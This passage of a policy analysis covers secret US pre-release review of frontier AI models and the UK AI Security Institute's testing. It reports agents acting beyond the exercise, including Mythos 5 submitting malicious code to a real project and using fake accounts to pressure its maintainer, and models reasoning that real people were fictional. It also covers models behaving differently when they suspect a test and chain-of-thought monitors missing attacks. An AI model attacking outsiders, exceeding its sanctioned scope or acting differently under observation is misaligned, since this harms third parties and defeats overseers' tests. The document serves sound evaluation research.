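Leaving out American open models is harder to justify. Nobody can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

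Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported on 12 August that officials were still working on testing standards for the completed framework and on what NIST and the cybersecurity agency would do.

### The case for secrecy

A realistic test of hacking ability contains realistic attacks, so anyone who reads it learns about flaws they could exploit. A test of whether a model could break into a power company, for example, needs flaws that work on the software power companies use. Detailed results can be just as useful to an attacker. If a report says that a certain model wrote a working attack on an industrial controller after three prompts, a criminal can learn from it which model to use, what to target and how long to persist. The NSA has another reason to be cautious, since the tasks it considers difficult may reveal what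 its own hackers can do.

Secrecy also protects the test. A company that knows the exact pass mark could train a model to score just below it. Publishing the questions would risk benchmark contamination, since they could end up in the next model's training data.

Even the list of trusted partners is sensitive. A thief could use it to find organisations that have a powerful unreleased model, and an attacker could infer which hospitals and utilities lack the model's protection. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* cites reports that unauthorised users got into an early version of Mythos within weeks of Anthropic's first limited release.

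Fear of publication could also make companies less cooperative. The Congressional Research Service expects reviewers to ask them about their models' design, training data and weaknesses. Companies could answer cautiously or decline to take part, and a voluntary programme cannot compel them to participate or answer fully.

These are strong reasons to classify the tests, the detailed findings and perhaps the partners' names, but they don't justify hiding the procedure. Knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can object would not help anyone attack a power station. The order itself classified the tests but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That reply states the administration's preference but gives no security reason.

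### Objections from right and left

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues from a libertarian position that people want government evaluations as a second opinion on a company's claims, which a secret evaluation cannot give them. Outsiders may suspect favouritism when officials approve a model, or a grudge when they block one. Londoño also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damage after the government had cleared its model. He accepts that officials should withhold details that would help attackers, but wants them to decide on each detail separately.

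Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the public should not take the administration's good faith for granted, because it has retaliated against AI companies before.

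In September, more than two dozen free-market and consumer organisations, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The two sides would probably disagree about it once it was published, since free-market critics mainly fear that officials will obstruct safe products, while consumer groups fear that officials will approve dangerous ones. While the framework is secret, both fears are reasonable, because outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

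Nolan reports a more practical complaint from smaller developers, who expect customers to prefer closed models that have a government's approval. Semafor found concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. The framework would then fail, since it works only if companies take part.

### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that the government has good reason to review powerful models before release. She proposes judging whatever framework emerges by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

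| Question | What outsiders know | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | The NSA director decides, using classified tests | A public list of the relevant capabilities, the standard of evidence and the steps of the decision |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days, with no public rule on when the clock starts or what happens when it runs out | A fixed maximum, after which the company may release the model by default |
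| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations had it in August, under unpublished criteria | Published criteria |
| How can a developer object? | No appeal is publicly known | Written reasons, a route out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | The order requires no public reports | Yearly figures on reviews and outcomes, summaries for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction |

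The question about triggers is the most pressing for developers, because De Mooy thinks they should be able to predict whether a model will be covered before its training run ends. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a page on LessWrong, includes a related objection. Most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so if the threshold is classified, researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

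De Mooy's boldest proposal is to allow release once the time for review runs out. This would mainly prevent officials from delaying a model indefinitely by leaving a review unfinished. If reviewers found something alarming on day 29, officials could still stop the release by naming a law that allowed them to do so and explaining why. Export-control law, for example, gave them a way to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

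An appeal would be harder to arrange, because the order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. De Mooy wants the government to give a developer its evidence and reasoning, with only narrow redactions for national security. The developer already knows its own model, so the explanation would reveal little new to it beyond the government's methods.

Statistics are the easiest request to grant, because saying, for example, that officials reviewed nine models, took an average of 22 days and restricted one would not reveal how to attack anything. If officials stopped reporting, De Mooy proposes that they notify Congress or an inspector general, and that the review eventually lapse unless Congress renewed it.

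She also points out that the review looks at one model at a time, whereas some dangers come from many agents working together. The Hugging Face break-in was one such case, and testing a single agent might have revealed much less of the danger.

### Public thresholds and classified tests

Export controls show that a government can publish a threshold and keep its methods secret. American rules on encryption have long used public figures such as the length of a key in bits. A software company can check its product against the published figure to see whether the rules apply, without learning how the NSA would try to break its encryption. Rules on computer hardware similarly use measures of performance such as processor speed.

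The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of a key, but nobody knows how well a model can hack until someone tests it. The closest public equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which California and the EU already use. It is easy to measure, but a company can stay just under a threshold, and later training can make a model much more capable without adding much to the total.

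De Mooy therefore treats computation only as a screen. A company whose model passed a published computation threshold should contact the government, which would then use the classified tests to decide whether the model was covered. Companies could learn roughly what the tests look for from a published list of worrying capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help. Officials could revise the threshold and the list as the technology changed.

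The government has already published results of this sort. Its July assessment of Kimi K3 compares the model's scores with those of other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. A single chart of success rates showed readers how dangerous the model was relative to its competitors without helping anyone carry out an attack. The NSA's own tests may be more sensitive than ExploitBench, but its reviewers could publish a similar summary.

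### Models that companies never put forward

The order's 30-day period runs back from a planned release date, so a company that plans no release has no date to count from. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that strongly supports Trump's June measures, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside the leading companies were about two months ahead of anything the public could use.

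The Institute thinks the gap is probably growing, because companies now release some models to selected partners first. It also notes that the government cannot see into Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and has never released a model. The June shutdown had the same gap, because the leaked letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors. One successor reportedly finished training later that month without facing any controls, so Anthropic's foreign staff could in principle have lost access to Mythos 5 while using a better model.

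The Institute's main worry is theft. A foreign government that stole a model American officials had never seen could gain better hacking tools than the United States was using to defend itself. The models' own behaviour is an equally good reason to close the gap, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

The order lets a company ask about models "under development", and the Institute's first proposal is to read that phrase as covering internal models as soon as they surpass all the company's other models. But at the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This spares reviewers from testing unfinished versions, but they may not see a model until the company's staff have used it for months.

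The Institute's second proposal is that the president require companies to hand over their best internal models, which he would need a law to do. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, but companies would probably fight this use in court.

Its third proposal is regular reporting, perhaps every month, on the capabilities of internal models, the computing power they use and their security weaknesses. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their largest training runs, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Reporting would be the least intrusive of the three options, and California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But benchmark scores measure only what a model can do, so officials reading OpenAI's scores in June might still not have known that its agents were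 leaving one another messages.

### Efforts to make the White House publish it

Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework on 7 August, along with the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the review. It had received no records when it sued on 1 September. Only one of the four had addressed the substance of the request, saying a reply would take more than 20 days. The group asked the court to order disclosure by 30 September, arguing that Californian legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal rules. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House has defended keeping parts of the evaluation secret.

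The framework was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of the month, six companies signed separate White House pledges on audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes these pledges as a continuation of self-regulation. Congress could replace the arrangement with a published statute such as the FRONTIER Act, but has not.

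The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to the latest detailed account, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). No release or revision has come to light since. Conner asks, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents American companies from sharing their models with other governments.

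## The UK AI Security Institute and models that recognise tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, as the US government does, but publishes much more of its findings. It depends on companies' consent because, unlike the European Commission, it cannot demand access to a model. Some of the newest models also often recognise that a task may be a test, a problem that legal powers would not solve.

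### A tester that companies can turn away

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million, and it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and now describes itself as the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, had attracted £27 million by February 2026.

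AISI gets the models it tests through agreements with companies. It lists "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft that began in May 2026. It tests models before and after release, and companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI has also tried to defeat the systems some companies use to monitor their own agents, which an evaluator with access only to a public API could not do.

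No law requires companies to submit models to AISI or to delay a release because of what it finds. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. AISI had tested it beforehand and found that, in simulations, it attacked unauthorised targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI published this finding on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), after customers had been using the model for more than three weeks. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the finding does not describe the product as sold.

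That same month, Anthropic for the first time released a model without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company gave Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American vetting organisations before releasing it to selected users. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. That explains who could use the model, but Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving out AISI. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

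Anthropic may not have made the decision alone, since American officials had shut down its previous models in June and still helped decide which foreigners got access. AISI had also paused its riskiest hacking tests after a July accident involving an Anthropic model. The pause cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI still tested Astra in simulation.

The breach did not last. AISI's published experiments from October include Mythos 5.1, and the institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. But a government that learns about a model a month late cannot warn anyone before people start using it. A private member's bill presented in September would have the British government monitor and restrict possible precursors of superintelligent AI, though few such bills become law without ministers' support.

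### What a model can do and what it will do

Tests can clearly show that a model is able to do something dangerous. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult *cyber range* (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI had built. Failure would have been weaker evidence that the models lacked the ability, partly because AISI has found that agents often succeed at harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power.

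Finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring its ability, according to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. The tester has to create an opportunity that resembles real use, then work out whether the model behaved well because of its training or because it noticed something artificial. In one set of tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI called the result encouraging but said it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised a test.

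Building a convincing test is difficult even for specialists. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

### The July 2026 accident

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise in which agents could do real harm. It asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, gave them access to the open internet because a real attacker would have it, and ran them without the usual safeguards against hacking. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems.

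AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it attempted a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software that the real target might install. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says nobody came to harm.

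Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. OpenAI's agents had also been working on impossible tasks when they broke into Hugging Face earlier that month. The institute had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

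Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a simpler criticism in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the magazine that the experiment was good science and that AISI was right to disclose it, but agreed that monitoring should have been running from the start.

AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

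### Replaying the attack

In its private reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken real people for fictional ones, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with a simulated internet.

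An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for its history, so the system replaces the history with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added between zero and 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran each version 25 times to see whether the model continued its attack. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would hurt a real person and whether it was within the rules.

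About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to usually answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", attacks fell to three in 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts about the victim, although a tester would want no attacks at all.

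Five other models also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would hurt real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did. The size of this gap depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a kind of motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusion that let it continue the task regardless of the evidence. They compiled 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fictional world. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and weaker Anthropic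 models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

An auditor who only asks a model questions could miss this inconsistency. Mythos 5 could have correctly said that it would be wrong to attack a stranger's software, and the auditor would still have learned nothing about how it behaved in the middle of a difficult task. These results all come from hacking exercises, so the inconsistency may not appear in other kinds of work.

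AISI was also investigating an accident in its own laboratory, with help from the company that made the model, and the findings could have harmed both organisations. A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR for an independent review.

### Why newer models did better

To find out whether the July incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them several times. Each challenge named a permitted target and gave the model a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise and, when it didn't try, why it stopped.

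| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its chain of thought for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
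| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that stops only at obstacles may go further once it can overcome them. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of memory in about three-quarters of its runs.

Anthropic's later models seem to have improved greatly on Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment, which is the safer position on this evidence.

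### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness covers two kinds of suspicion, which can distort a test result in opposite directions. A model may think its surroundings are simulated and so do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is. Or it may think somebody is checking its conduct and behave better than usual.

The first kind causes trouble in Astra's case. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32% figure might overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as fake. Mythos 5 did so wrongly in July, and OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76% of its models' internal work.

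Researchers have three main ways to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. First, they can search its chain of thought, but this misses anything the model does not write down. Second, they can ask the model afterwards what the exercise was for, but the question may itself prompt the suspicion. When AISI asked Mythos 5, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. Third, they can look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity.

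The highest figure so far comes from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a careful person given a strange assignment might also wonder whether it was a test. But when a model raises the question nearly every time, testers have very few runs in which they can be sure it didn't affect the model's behaviour.

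### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. A tester runs it 100 times and sees nothing wrong. The chance of that happening is:

- **If the model never suspects a test:** 0.90^100 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 38,000.
- **If it suspects a test in 96% of runs:** (1 − 0.04 × 0.10)^100 ≈ 0.67, or about 2 in 3.

In the first case, a clean result almost rules out a model this bad. In the second, the same model would usually pass, because only about four of the 100 runs show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

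The result depends heavily on the assumption that suspicion stops all misbehaviour, but some evidence suggests the effect is smaller. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o-series models. Removing the models' awareness of a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding awareness lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

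If suspicion only halved the hypothetical model's misbehaviour, from 10% to 5%, the chance of 100 clean runs would be about 1 in 200, and the test would still be very informative. So how often a model suspects a test matters less than how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. Outsiders know a good deal about how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test, but almost nothing about how that suspicion affects what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the model's system card estimates neither the direction nor the size of the change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so it would be natural for the company to measure this effect.

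### Readable reasoning

Testers who cannot read a model's weights rely heavily on its chain of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues say that without it they could not have understood the July incident at all. The actions alone would have shown that Mythos 5 attacked a stranger, but not that its reasoning had led it to the false conclusion that the stranger was fictional.

AISI could read the full reasoning of every model in that investigation, which most outsiders can't do. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that OpenAI deliberately gives its customers only summaries of its reasoning models' thoughts, and that Google's programming interface does not return the full text either. A company that stops sharing models with AISI therefore also removes one of the few outsiders able to read their full reasoning.

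Companies also rely on this text. They commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and reasoning, and *monitorability* is the extent to which the monitor can catch misbehaviour. An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most frontier models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning had not reduced monitorability much at the scale used at the time.

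The more recent evidence is worse. AISI's December report says several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model fits this pattern. Yet according to *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a LessWrong post that doubts how much chain-of-thought monitors can catch, OpenAI had said it was using them to flag risky actions during Astra's training and evaluation. OpenAI was relying on an increasingly unreliable method to monitor a model it classed as having critical hacking ability.

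*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The model's text may leave out the information that matters, the text may present it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear text. According to the paper, the first is the most urgent, because newer models can do more without writing anything down, and a monitor can't find information that is missing from the text.

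The paper also reports that training models specifically to be monitorable made them easier to monitor, even when their reasoning had already become less informative. Nobody yet knows how well these gains survive further training. Developers could meanwhile show outsiders how quickly the problem is growing by reporting the five indicators recommended in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which include whether outside parties can read the reasoning and how much it helps a monitor detect misbehaviour. At least one leading developer has already disclosed each of them.

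Mythos 5 poses a different problem because its reasoning was readable but wrong. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident in Anthropic's own testing, because the model's account made its actions sound legitimate. A monitor that relies on a model's description of its situation can miss an attack even when the model describes it in plain English. It needs an independent source of facts, such as a record of which servers the agent contacted and who owns them.

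### What interpretability adds

Interpretability tools can find signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it does not write this down. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes one that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. When researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6, they found signs of unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. This contrast is worrying because it suggests that the model can often tell a test from real work. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's internal analysis of the later Mythos Preview found private suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

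Anthropic has since tried to separate cases where a model only suspects a test from cases where that suspicion affects a decision. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice. As cheema reports, Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. AISI's 96% counts every case where the model considered that it might be in a test, so it does not conflict with the 43%.

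These tools are the most promising way to tell whether a clean result deserves trust, but they are far from sufficient. A score of 6 indicates that awareness influenced a choice, but not what the model would otherwise have chosen. The readouts are also interpretations, and researchers have no independent record of what the model suspected to check them against. An obvious next step is to suppress the internal signal of suspicion, rerun the test and compare the results. But changing a model's internal activity can have side effects, as Sheshadri and colleagues found when an attempt to make models more honest produced false confessions.

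Access is another obstacle, because nearly all of this internal evidence comes from the developers, who have the weights. AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 relied on the model's actions, written reasoning and answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they describe their evidence as indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained it. An outside tester with the weights and training records could at least try to confirm their suspicion.

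Some behaviour may not appear in any test short enough to run in the weeks before a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by Anthropic's staff. The paper concludes that pre-release testing remains necessary but that control should rest mainly on gradual deployment and continuous monitoring. Real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But the records of that work belong to the company, and AISI can read them only if the company agrees.
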